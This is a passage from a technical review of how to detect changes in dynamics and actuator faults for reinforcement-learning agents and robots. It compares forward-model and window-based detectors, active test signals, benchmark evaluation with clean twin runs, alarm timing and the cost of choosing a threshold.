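In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) were early to vary physical parameters over a wide, graded range. They changed gravity, masses, pole length and motor force in CartPole to between a tenth and ten times the default. In Pendulum, the range was a twentieth to twenty times the default. They then tested detection on versions in which the trained agent failed.

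Their scores measured uncertainty in the agent's own networks and used no forward model, so, like ensemble disagreement, they responded to physics only indirectly. Even very large changes were only moderately detectable. In CartPole, an ensemble had an average AUROC of 0.88 when the pole was four times as long and 0.77 when gravity was ten times as strong. In Pendulum, the best average was 0.66 when gravity was five times as strong.

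The main results also give the best of five trials. For CartPole with eight times normal gravity, one method's best AUROC was 0.99 but its average was 0.82. The paper reports detection for only a few of the parameter values, so it doesn't show how detection improves as a change grows.

Much smaller changes are detectable when the model is accurate. Münster, Brøndt and colleagues (2026), in *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, simulated six masses connected by springs and reduced the stiffness of three springs. Their model was a Kalman filter with the correct equations for the undamaged system, so the results are closer to a best case than to what a learned network would achieve. Each run lasted 800 steps, or 16 seconds. They used 200 fault-free runs to set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, apparently per run.

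When only the ordinary load shook the masses, the detector found a 5 per cent loss of stiffness in every run, taking 30 steps on average when the fault began at step 150. It found a 0.5 per cent loss in 62 per cent of runs, after an average of 320 steps. When the smaller fault began at step 400, leaving less time to gather evidence, the detector found it in 36 per cent of runs.

They measure evidence with the non-centrality parameter, which is twice the evidence in nats. It rose from 27 to 3,429 when the fault became ten times as large, roughly the hundredfold increase expected because the parameter grows with the square of the shift. The average detection delay fell only about tenfold, partly because the average excludes runs in which the detector missed the smaller fault.

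Results from real robots with learned models have been coarser. The smallest change in Beddow and colleagues' crane tests was a 25 per cent loss of speed in one motor. With precise measurements, their best detector reached an average precision of 0.93, compared with 0.77 for cameras alone.

The detector also estimated motor strength, with an average error of 17 percentage points using precise measurements and 18 using cameras. These errors are more than half the size of a 25 per cent loss, so the estimates can show that a motor is weak but not reliably how weak it is.

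When noisier cameras replaced the precise sensors, average precision fell by a mean of 44 per cent for the methods that relied on prediction error alone. The type of model also mattered. A physics simulator that the researchers had fitted to the crane scored 0.77 with precise measurements, while a learned world model without their additions scored 0.86.

In these figures, an unaltered run counted as correct only if it triggered no alarm, and an altered run only if an alarm came during the anomaly. The paper does not report a separate false-alarm rate or how soon the first alarm came, so the figures do not give an operating point. Its closest figure for detection delay is the four seconds that the estimates of motor strength took to settle.

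Experiments on four-legged robots suggest that larger changes are visible, though the robots' systems were built for control, not for raising alarms. *CARO* (2026) doubled a robot's torso mass from 5.6 to 11.2 kilograms while it walked. The residuals, which are the differences from its model's predictions, changed by different amounts across the twelve joints, consistent with the load shifting between the legs. But the residuals were well above zero even before the change, because they also included ordinary contact forces and a modelling approximation. A detector would have to compare them with their usual values in clean runs, not with zero.

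*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) compared a simulator fixed to a robot's original physics with a learned model that also uses recent history. It weakened the robot's joints or added a payload. The simulator's prediction error rose steeply even at the mildest setting, 0.1, while the learned model largely compensated for the change. The fixed simulator is therefore more useful for detection, although the paper measured only prediction error and did not test alarms.

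### Making hidden changes visible

*Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) distinguishes passive diagnosis, which uses measurements from routine operation, from active diagnosis, which adds a test signal to reveal faults. A common goal in active diagnosis is to find the smallest signal that makes a fault detectable, so that the test disturbs normal operation as little as possible.

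A force that alternates between 1.5 and −0.5 is a good test signal for the heavier block. The block speeds up and brakes on alternate steps, while its velocity stays between about 1.0 and 1.1. Each step now provides about 0.36 nats, so the detector needs around 20 steps instead of 5,200. The prediction errors change sign with the acceleration, so the detector has to reverse the sign of every other error before adding them up.

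The existing data cover the velocities in this test but not the forces, because the frozen policy rarely applies a force far from 0.5. A network not trained on such forces could predict badly and cause a false alarm. The engineer should therefore run the same test on the unaltered machine and include those transitions in both the fitting and the calibration data.

An agent can also learn its own tests. Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021), in *GalilAI*, trained agents in environments where one property varied, such as mass, and then changed a property that had been constant, such as gravity. Their method works as follows:

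1. The agent selects the training environments that most resemble the new one.
2. It searches for a sequence of actions whose outcomes split all these environments into two well-separated groups.
3. If the new environment ends up in a group of its own, the agent concludes that something unfamiliar has changed.

The agents learned to fall freely to test gravity, to do headstands to test mass without being misled by friction, and to use their bodies as sails to test wind. With a simulated three-fingered robot, the method gave no false alarms over ten runs per setting. But for two simulated running and hopping robots, it often missed changes in mass to 0.8 or 1.2 times the default, and small changes in gravity were even harder to detect.

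Sontakke and colleagues compared their method with ensembles of probabilistic forward models, which did worse, with either low accuracy or many false alarms. That baseline fitted one ensemble to the old environment and another to the new one, then measured the difference between them, so the comparison doesn't show how a fixed forward model would have performed with the same well-chosen actions. Searching for a test also requires repeated attempts in the changed environment, which could be slow or dangerous on a real machine.

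Münster and colleagues instead calculate the test signal from the model. They choose forces that maximize the expected evidence, with a combined size of at most about 0.22 newtons. The largest component of the ordinary load was 0.5 newtons. The table shows the share of runs in which the detector found a fault that began at step 150, and the average delay in those runs.

| Loss of stiffness | No test signal | Signal planned in advance | Signal replanned at every step |
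|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent, three known springs | 62%, 320 steps | 100%, 165 steps | 100%, 158 steps |
| 5 per cent, three known springs | 100%, 30 steps | 100%, 18 steps | 100%, 18 steps |
| 0.5 per cent, one unknown spring | 15%, 338 steps | 45%, 415 steps | 68%, 346 steps |
| 5 per cent, one unknown spring | 100%, 97 steps | 100%, 40 steps | 100%, 24 steps |

In the rows with an unknown spring, the frequencies of the load also drifted, so a signal planned in advance fell out of phase with the load. In the third row, the delay appears longer with the test signals only because they revealed faults that the passive detector missed. Knowing which spring to test would have raised the best detection rate in that row from 68 to 88 per cent.

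Small test signals can also distinguish between similar models of a system under feedback control. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) simulated a feedback-controlled system with five candidate models whose parameters differed by 0.5 to 2 per cent. A test signal with limited energy made it possible to identify the correct model after 400 steps.

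To detect dormant faults, Nguyen and Huynh use a library of short test movements that each exercise one actuator. They predict how a healthy actuator and a faulty one would respond, then measure how far the observed response lies in the direction of the fault. Like the test on the block, this uses the signs of the errors. After each movement, the method updates the probability that each actuator is faulty and picks the next movement with the greatest expected benefit for its cost.

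Compared with randomly chosen movements, this method raised the detection rate from 8.5 to 75 per cent on the simulated HalfCheetah, from 8.5 to 55.5 per cent on Ant and from 30.5 to 73.5 per cent on Walker2D. On Hopper and Swimmer, random movements found at least 88 per cent of faults. On Humanoid, the method found 16.5 per cent of faults, while another way of choosing movements found 24 per cent. In a test of tight deadlines, the average detection rate was 20 per cent with two movements and 48 per cent with four. These rates cover only robots with a fault, so they do not measure false alarms.

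The method assumes that at most one actuator has changed, and it needs examples of the fault for calibration. Nguyen and Huynh calibrated it on actuators with 35 per cent of their normal strength. The method's advantage in later tasks was largest for severe faults. It vanished when actuators kept around 65 to 70 per cent of their strength, because the responses were close to the noise.

A test can also distinguish between causes. For example, a push from rest separates a weak motor from doubled friction. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) scores each control input by how well it reveals a suspected fault and how well it separates that fault from the others.

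Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, consider a robot that drifts off course because of a loose wheel. The robot can't tell whether the fault is in its position estimate or its wheel, so they propose deliberate manoeuvres to find out. Their warning signal uses five forward models, trained on 300 normal transitions and then frozen so that they can't adapt to the fault. In a simulated walker, the signal's average rose from 0.04 in normal conditions to 0.33 when the actuators responded late.

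That increase is weak evidence of detection. The signal's formula includes the length of the delay as a known input, and a one-step delay adds 0.3 by itself. If the experiment used a one-step delay, the forward models' errors contributed almost nothing to the increase.

*Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) points out that a larger test input makes detection harder if it increases the model's uncertainty faster than it increases the effect of the fault. This happened when the block moved at v = 5 with doubled friction.

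Tests also take time away from the task. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, show that the amount of evidence gathered per step depends on the policy, and that the policy with the highest reward may be poor at revealing a change. They propose two evidence thresholds. The agent follows its usual policy until the evidence passes the lower threshold, then switches to actions that reveal more. It declares a change only when the evidence passes the upper threshold. In their simulations, this method earned more reward than passive detection.

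This saves effort when a change has some effect on the data from ordinary operation. A fault in an idle part does not affect this data, so the evidence would pass the lower threshold only by chance. Finding such a fault requires testing the part on a fixed schedule or before any task that depends on it.

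## Comparing detectors on clean and altered runs

In a simulator, researchers can alter the environment at a known step and check how well each detector separates altered steps from clean ones. The result depends partly on which clean steps they use. Danesh and Fern used the steps before the change in the same episode. This is convenient but can mislead, because a forward model's errors often grow as an episode goes on, even when nothing has changed.

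Suppose the block's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 in the first third of every clean episode and 0.03 afterwards, because the model fits later steps less well. If researchers label the later steps as altered without altering anything, the absolute error separates them from the early steps with an AUROC of 0.63. If doubling the friction shifts the later errors by 0.05, the AUROC is 0.87 against the early steps but 0.79 against the later steps of an unaltered episode.

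### Comparing each step with a clean twin

In July 2026 Mittag and colleagues built a method they call matched-time evaluation into OOD-RL-Bench, their benchmark for these detectors. Each altered run is paired with a clean run that uses the same policy and random seed. The benchmark compares every score after the change with the clean run's score at the same step, so drift that affects both runs equally cancels out.

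The comparison covered eight detectors on one LunarLander policy, with nine kinds of alteration and 20 altered runs of each kind. A detector that estimates how quickly neighbouring trajectories move apart had the largest drop in average AUROC, from 0.90 against earlier steps of the same run to 0.54 against the clean twin. It reached 0.81 on clean runs with false labels, so most of its apparent success came from drift. PEDM fell from 0.935 to 0.874, which was still the highest average against the clean twin.

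The twin does not remove the effect of sparse coverage. After a fault in the simulator, the two runs take different paths, and a detector can succeed just by flagging that the agent is in an unusual state. A density estimate was the best detector in this test for an actuator that sticks and repeats an old action, with an AUROC of 0.92. It measures how common each state was in the clean runs and ignores actions and transitions. Mittag and colleagues caution that its success does not show that it can identify actuator faults.

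The benchmark also shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still raise its alarm late. In one test, Mittag and colleagues multiplied every change in the lander's state by a constant. PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.61 with a factor of 1.15 to 0.93 with a factor of 2.2. But at 2.2, its first alarm still took 297 steps on average, in runs with 334 steps after the change. The threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data, and few altered steps exceeded it. A simpler detector based on rolling-window statistics had an AUROC of 0.90 and took 27 steps.

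Nasvytis and colleagues got a similar result with a cumulative-sum alarm. When they added a large constant offset to the actions in Reacher, PEDM's AUROC was 0.98, yet the alarm took an average of 192 steps to fire in episodes of about 200 steps.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

In November 2026 Mittag and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on the same benchmark. They used LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a miniature version of the Atari game Breakout, and trained ten policies in each environment. They collected clean episodes from each policy and used 30 to fit its detectors, 20 to learn how scores normally vary over an episode, 20 to set its thresholds and 20 for testing. They calculated uncertainty across policies because steps from one policy share the same behaviour and detectors, so they are not independent.

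They also fixed the severity of each alteration before running any detector, so they could not choose levels that favoured their own method. They used a pilot policy to measure how much each setting changed the data, for example how far the states moved from those of the clean twin. They then chose five tiers at about 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the largest effect they could achieve. They dropped combinations of environment and alteration in which a higher setting reduced the effect or made the simulator unstable.

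Thirty-nine of the 54 combinations of alteration and environment passed the screening. Only four kinds of alteration passed in all six environments: noise added to the observations, observations randomly set to zero, an abrupt shift in the observations, and a stuck actuator. Mittag and colleagues had planned to require at least six such kinds, but lowered the minimum to four after the screening and before testing any detector.

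The table gives results for six of the fifteen detectors, averaged over those four alterations. ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility) is the paper's own detector. The third column gives the share of clean steps that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of altered steps. The delay is measured at a separate threshold, which allows false alarms on about 5 per cent of clean steps.

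| Detector | AUROC | Clean steps flagged | Delay in steps | Microseconds per transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 |
| Prediction error of one forward model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 | 18,439 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| Distance from the average clean state | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 |

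ACTI's lead was largest for weak alterations. In the weakest tier, its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM and 0.809 for the single forward model. In the strongest tiers, it led by only 0.01 to 0.02. PEDM's AUROC was on average only 0.006 higher than the single forward model's, and PEDM took about 350 times as long to score a transition.

A detector that raised alarms at random on 5 per cent of steps would have an average delay of about 20 steps, so ACTI's average of 11 steps is a modest improvement. PEDM's average delay in the July benchmark was 272 steps. The alterations and environments differed, but the lower threshold in November probably accounts for most of the reduction in delay.

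### Where ACTI's advantage came from

ACTI compares a transition with its reversal:

1. A forward network predicts the change in state from the current state and action. A reverse network predicts the step back from the next state to the current one, given the same action.
2. The detector converts each network's error into a log-likelihood and subtracts the reverse value from the forward one.
3. It measures how far this difference lies from its average at the same step of clean episodes, in either direction, and divides by the usual spread at that step.
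4. It averages the result over the latest 20 steps.

The subtraction is meant to cancel the ordinary difficulty of predicting a transition. If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, both likelihoods should be low and their difference should look normal.

To test this idea, Mittag and colleagues built a version with only the forward network and gave it the same calibration and smoothing. It worked just as well as the forward and reverse networks together. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher, a difference that could easily be chance, and its alarms came 2.2 steps sooner, a statistically significant difference. The reverse network alone also performed about as well as the pair.

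They suggest two possible reasons. Calibrating each step separately may already remove the difficulty that the subtraction was meant to cancel. The two networks also learn from the same transitions and action labels, so their errors may be correlated and the reverse network may add little information.

The block shows how far this correlation can go. Suppose the clean data cover a wide range of velocities, with forces chosen independently of velocity. The best reverse prediction is then

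old velocity = (new velocity − 0.1u) / 0.95.

The reverse error always equals the forward error divided by −0.95, and its standard deviation equals the forward one divided by 0.95. When friction doubles at v = 1, both errors have a magnitude of 2.5 standard deviations. Both log-likelihoods therefore fall by 3.125 nats, and subtracting one from the other removes all evidence of the change. ACTI did detect alterations in the simulators, so the cancellation there was far from complete. But the subtraction risks hiding changes and has no measured benefit, and Mittag and colleagues recommend the forward-only version.

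The other design choices had these effects:

| Design choice | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using one | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Calibrating each step of the episode separately | +0.009 | −16.4 |
| Giving the networks the action | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Adding a measure of how common the state and action are | −0.001 | +4.7 |

The effects in the first two rows come from the middle severity tier, and the others are averages over all five tiers.

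ACTI's AUROC was 0.041 higher than PEDM's, and smoothing alone raised AUROC by about that much. PEDM scored each step separately, so the comparison does not show that an ensemble is worse than a pair of small networks. PEDM might close much of the gap with the same smoothing and calibration. An engineer who already has a forward model should try those two additions before replacing the model.

Calibrating each step separately works only if episodes unfold similarly, so that step 300 of one clean episode resembles step 300 of another. A machine that runs continuously has no comparable step number. For a robot that repeats a task, the phase of the task could replace the step number.

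The measured effect of the action also depends heavily on the evaluation. In an early trial with one policy and no clean twins, giving the networks the action seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09, nine times the final figure. When Mittag and colleagues put false labels on clean runs, eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, separated the late steps from the early ones.

### Results for changed dynamics

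Three of the four shared alterations edit the recorded observations after the run has ended, so they affect neither the environment nor the agent's behavior. Only the stuck actuator changes the run itself. An average AUROC of 0.958 therefore provides little evidence about detecting changes in friction or mass.

The appendix to the November study contains more relevant results. Dynamics scaling multiplies each change in state by a constant of up to 2.5, and the simulator continues from the altered state. For the block, this would be much like reducing its mass. Gradual drift reaches the same multiplier over 200 steps, or 400 in Breakout. HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid are absent because strong settings made their simulators unstable. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the severity tiers, using the version of ACTI that does not receive the action.

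| Detector | LunarLander, scaling | LunarLander, drift | Acrobot, scaling | Acrobot, drift | Breakout, scaling | Breakout, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI without actions | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| PEDM | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Prediction error of one forward model | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| DEXTER | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
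| Rolling-window statistics | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Every detector does worse here than in the main comparison. PEDM's average falls from 0.92 to 0.79, and the single forward model's falls from 0.91 to 0.76. Gradual drift is harder to detect than scaling in every case, partly because the alteration is still small for many of the steps labelled as altered.

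LunarLander and Acrobot are better tests of changed dynamics than Breakout, where the alteration acts on the observations the agent receives. In those two environments, PEDM averages 0.84 and ACTI without actions averages 0.83. With actions, ACTI scores 0.81 and 0.72 in LunarLander and 0.96 for scaling in Acrobot, about level with PEDM. Most of ACTI's advantage in the main comparison therefore disappears when the dynamics themselves change.

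Ensemble disagreement, which does not use the observed outcome, performs close to chance in LunarLander and Acrobot. It performs much better in the main comparison because corrupted observations immediately differ from the training data.

Changes that affect only one action are even harder to detect. In Acrobot, no detector scored above 0.65 on them. In Breakout, ACTI scored 0.89 and PEDM 0.60, so the ranking depends heavily on the environment.

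### Detectors without a forward model

Nasvytis and colleagues object to forward models that score one step at a time. They argue that many real faults cause errors that are correlated over time. For example, a smudge on a lens distorts every image in a similar way. A slight disturbance may also never make any single transition look wrong.

Their detector, DEXTER, uses the latest ten observations instead. For each dimension of the state, it calculates hundreds of statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It then uses an isolation forest, which splits clean data at random values until each point is on its own. Unusual points take fewer splits to isolate, so they get higher scores. DEXTER has one forest per dimension and averages their scores.

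To test the objection, they trained policies in environments where each random noise value was independent. They then changed only the correlation, making each value depend on the value one or two steps earlier while keeping the overall amount of noise the same. In the simplest test, the observation consisted only of this noise. PEDM's average AUROC was 0.51 and DEXTER's was 0.86.

PEDM could hardly have done better with a score based on the size of each prediction error. A model trained on independent noise can only predict the average, so its error equals the noise. If the size of the noise doesn't change between clean and altered runs, the size of the error doesn't either, and the AUROC should be 0.5.

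For the block, the alteration can even reduce the prediction error. Suppose the speed sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a forward model with the correct equation predicts each reading from the last one. If the noise is independent from step to step, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.072. If each noise value is instead 0.95 times the previous one plus a small random part, with the same overall spread, the standard deviation of the errors falls to 0.025, so the altered steps look more normal than the clean ones.

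But the errors still contain evidence of the change. The correlation between successive errors goes from −0.46 to zero, and their mean square falls by almost 90%. A detector could find the change by comparing both quantities with their clean values over a window, much as engineers test a Kalman filter's innovations for correlation. The objection therefore applies to one-step scores based on error size, but a forward model can support other scores.

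Aljaafari and colleagues asked how many of DEXTER's statistics are necessary. Their detector, DEEDEE, replaces all 794 with two, the mean of the window and a measure of how close the latest value x is to the earlier values xᵢ:

similarity = s × exp(−Σᵢ (x − xᵢ)² / σ²),

where s and σ are constants. The mean responds to a lasting offset and the similarity to a change in the short-term pattern. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

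The table shows the published AUROCs, averaged over the tests common to all three detectors. The first two rows cover Cartpole and Reacher. The last two cover changes to the actions, body mass and external force in Reacher.

| Alteration | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise becomes correlated | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Noise in the state itself becomes correlated | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
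| Minor changes to actions, mass and force | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Severe changes to actions, mass and force | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The table uses the original figures from Nasvytis and colleagues for DEXTER's results on body mass. Aljaafari and colleagues report higher figures for Reacher, but these are identical to their figures for Pusher, which suggests a copying error. They also tuned σ on 100 further episodes, so the comparison favours DEEDEE if those episodes included altered runs.

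Window-based detectors clearly do better when noise becomes correlated, and PEDM does better when physical changes are severe. Surprisingly, DEXTER scores lower on severe changes than on minor ones. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to the longer window DEXTER needs. In Cartpole, a severe change can make the pole fall before the window fills with altered steps, but that does not obviously explain the result in Reacher.

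The results for minor changes are less certain, because both studies took their clean steps from before the change in the same episode. With clean twins, DEXTER scored 0.780 in the weakest tier of the November comparison, below PEDM's 0.827. The alterations were different, so this does not refute the earlier finding, but it shows that DEXTER's advantage on weak changes is not general. The comparison did not include DEEDEE. The most similar detector it included uses rolling-window statistics (means, spreads and differences between successive values), and averaged 0.90 on the four shared alterations and 0.72 on scaling and drift.

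DEXTER and DEEDEE do not receive the agent's actions, so they cannot distinguish changes in the observations caused by the environment from those caused by the agent's behavior. They are useful as a second alarm for faults that build up over time, but not as a test of whether the dynamics have changed.

### Why PEDM's scores differ between studies

PEDM's published results range from chance to near perfection:

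| Study | Alteration | PEDM's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nasvytis and colleagues | Noise becomes correlated, three groups of tests | Averages of 0.51, 0.57 and 0.59 |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | Minor changes to actions, mass and force | Average of 0.65 |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | Severe changes to actions, mass and force | Average of 0.93 |
| Aljaafari and colleagues | The same kinds of change in Pusher, minor and severe | 0.50 to 0.84 |
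| Prashant and colleagues | Physical parameters set at random | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Mittag and colleagues, July | Nine alterations in LunarLander | Average of 0.87 |
| Mittag and colleagues, November | Four shared alterations in six environments | Average of 0.92 |
| Mittag and colleagues, November | Dynamics scaling and gradual drift | 0.67 to 0.95 |

The size of the alteration explains much of the spread in results. PEDM does well on the severe perturbations that Haider and colleagues designed it to detect. In the July benchmark, changing only the multiplier in LunarLander raised PEDM's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.93. Nasvytis and colleagues found almost the same range between minor and severe changes.

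The kind of alteration matters as much. A corrupted observation usually differs clearly from the model's prediction right away, but correlated noise may not make individual errors larger. A detector's average score will therefore look better over many corrupted sensors than over changes in physics. Haider and colleagues warned in 2024 that standard evaluations can mislead, depending on how researchers define an unknown situation.

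The choice of clean steps has a smaller effect. In the July benchmark, using clean twins lowered PEDM's average by 0.06. Drift can change other results by different amounts or in the opposite direction, because some scores fall over a clean episode.

Differences in implementation, such as how PEDM combines its sampled next states, may explain some of the rest. Severity does not easily explain the Pusher results. Seven of the ten AUROCs are exactly 0.80, and PEDM scored 0.50 when the actions were multiplied by a constant, whether the change was minor or severe. In Reacher, it scored 0.62 for the minor change and 0.95 for the severe one. A new detector that beats PEDM only in Pusher may therefore do so because it was compared with a weak version of PEDM.

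## Whether the alarm comes in time and concerns real danger

An alarm that correctly detects a change in dynamics can still be useless if the policy copes with the change or the alarm comes too late for anyone to act on it. For example, when Domberg and Schildbach weakened a random joint of a simulated walker, the walker sometimes kept walking almost as before. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful only if it raises a model's average loss more than a chosen tolerance above its normal level.

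Reacting to a harmless shift can itself reduce performance. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) raised gravity to 1.5 times its normal value for a walker that kept learning. With no special response to the change, the agent recovered to a return of about 900, roughly its earlier level. An agent that discarded its old data in response levelled off at about 716, because much of that data was still valid.

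### A robot arm and an altered box

The most direct test of whether alarms prevent harm is the 2024 experiment by Haider and colleagues. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a box and move it to a target, and its trained policy succeeded in 99 of 100 unaltered episodes. They froze the policy and ran 100 episodes with each of five alterations. They counted a drop as dangerous if the box fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table or floor, which never happened in the unaltered episodes.

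They compared PEDM with two other detectors. One measured the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the clean data, and the other was a recurrent network that predicted the next several states. The last three columns of the table give PEDM's results.

| Alteration | Successes | Episodes with a dangerous drop | Preventable drops | Average warning needed, in steps | AUROC | Drops caught in time | False positives |
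|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Box slides at 0.25 metres per second | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

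With the heavy box, the successes and the dangerous drops add up to 112 over 100 episodes, so at least 12 episodes included both. In those episodes, the arm presumably dropped the box and picked it up again. A monitor that checked only whether the task succeeded would have missed those drops.

The AUROC treats every step of an altered episode as altered, whether or not anything dangerous happened. By that measure the three detectors were almost equal, with averages of 0.89 to 0.90. To find out whether they warned early enough, Haider and colleagues set each threshold at the 99th percentile of clean scores and then worked out how much warning each drop required:

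1. They restored the initial conditions of an episode that ended in a dangerous drop.
2. They replayed it, but stopped moving the arm one step before the drop.
3. If the box still fell, they replayed the episode again and stopped the arm one step earlier.
4. They repeated this until the box no longer fell, or until they reached the start of the episode.

An alarm counted as timely if it came before the last step at which stopping the arm prevented the drop. The detectors differed more on this measure. Averaged over the five alterations, PEDM caught 65 per cent of drops in time, the recurrent network 55 per cent and the distance measure 52 per cent. For the sphere, all three had an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98, but the recurrent network and the distance measure often raised the alarm only after the drop.

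PEDM's false-positive rate averaged 81 per cent, but this figure needs care. The published rates match counts taken from altered episodes alone, such as 39 of the 70 heavy-box episodes without a dangerous drop. These alarms may have been right that the box had changed, and were wrong only as predictions of danger. As a detector of dynamics shifts, PEDM deserves credit for them. (The box near the table's edge is an exception, because there the dynamics were normal and only the starting position was unusual.)

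PEDM warned in time for 29 per cent of the drops with the sliding box, or 20 drops. Stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68, so PEDM caught most of the preventable ones. It did worse with the heavy box, where all 30 drops were preventable and it warned in time for only 13.

Some of those 13 warnings may have been due to chance. If an episode has 50 steps and the scores are independent, a threshold at the 99th percentile raises at least one false alarm in about 40 per cent of clean episodes. Haider and colleagues do not report that rate.

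The heavy box is hard to catch because the detector receives only positions and movements, which don't reveal the weight until the arm begins to lift. A force sensor might help. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated grasps that failed because of a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. A classifier identified the cause in 99 per cent of cases from force and gripper data, but in only 55 per cent from camera images. The classifier used data from whole failed attempts, so the result does not show how early the force data would give a warning.

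### The last useful moment

The warning time needed depends on the response as well as the fault. Haider and colleagues' fallback was to stop moving the arm, but a controller that lowered the box gently might have needed less warning.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this dependence on simulated robots that use camera images to follow natural-language instructions. They saved the state every 8 or 10 steps and restarted each failed episode many times from each saved state. With one policy, only 14 of 66 failures had a saved state from which carrying on gave an estimated success rate of at least 50 per cent. When the robot first paused, released its grip where necessary and pulled back, the number rose to 33. For 32 failures, neither response reached 50 per cent from any saved state.

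An earlier alarm is not always better. In 8 of 20 failures checked more closely, the chance that the scripted manoeuvre would work rose and fell during the episode. Haider and colleagues searched backwards only until they found one step at which stopping worked, and they counted any earlier alarm as timely. Some of those alarms might have stopped the arm at a worse moment.

A detector can also learn the deadline directly. In *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm carries an object on a flat tray at full speed, and the run fails if the object falls off. Shangguan and colleagues found the deadline, the last moment when an emergency stop would still keep the object on the tray, by binary search. They replayed each failed run with a later stop if the object had stayed on and an earlier one if it had fallen. Ten detectors trained without failure data, none of them a forward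 model, flagged every simulated run, so their precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was no higher than the share of runs that failed, which was at most 39 per cent. A network trained on the deadlines reached 99.5 per cent precision and caught 99.5 per cent of failures in time.

Much of that advantage probably comes from having examples of failure, which are rarely available for a change nobody anticipated. But their milder response, slowing the robot as the predicted risk rose, would suit any detector. In one run the robot finished in 1.3 seconds without dropping the object, compared with a planned 1.2 seconds at full speed and at least 1.8 seconds if it had moved slowly throughout.

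### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1 episode in 100 is altered, and the detector catches 90 per cent of altered episodes and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of clean ones. Out of 10,000 episodes, 100 are altered, and 90 of those trigger an alarm. The 9,900 clean episodes produce 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 per cent, come from altered episodes.

If 30 per cent of the altered episodes are dangerous, as with the heavy box, and the detector catches dangerous and harmless changes equally often, then 27 of the 585 alarms, or less than 5 per cent, concern real danger. This count includes alarms that come too late.

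For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9 per cent of clean episodes with the detection rate still at 90 per cent. The low precision also reduces detection in practice, because operators learn from false alarms to disregard alerts, as Mittag and colleagues warn. An operator who ignores every second alarm reduces a detection rate of 90 per cent to 45 per cent.

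### What a miss and an interruption cost

Calibrating a threshold on clean runs fixes the false-alarm rate, but that rate should depend on the losses involved. The table continues the example with three possible thresholds. We assume that every altered episode is dangerous, that any alarm during an altered episode comes in time, and that each interruption causes a loss of 1 unit. The last three columns give the total loss over 10,000 episodes.

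| Threshold | Altered episodes caught | Clean episodes with an alarm | Alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss costs 2 | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 60 | 50 | 160 | 560 | 2,560 |
| Medium | 75% | 1% | 174 | 25 | 224 | 424 | 1,424 |
| Low | 90% | 5% | 585 | 10 | 605 | 685 | 1,085 |

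Each row except the first has the lowest loss in one column. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one adds 411 alarms and prevents 15 misses, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 27 times as bad as an interruption. If an alarm calls a person, and a call is five times as bad as an automatic stop, then a miss as bad as 50 stops is only as bad as 10 calls, and the medium threshold becomes the best choice.

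Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derived a break-even false-alarm rate for robots that respond to an alarm by resetting and trying again:

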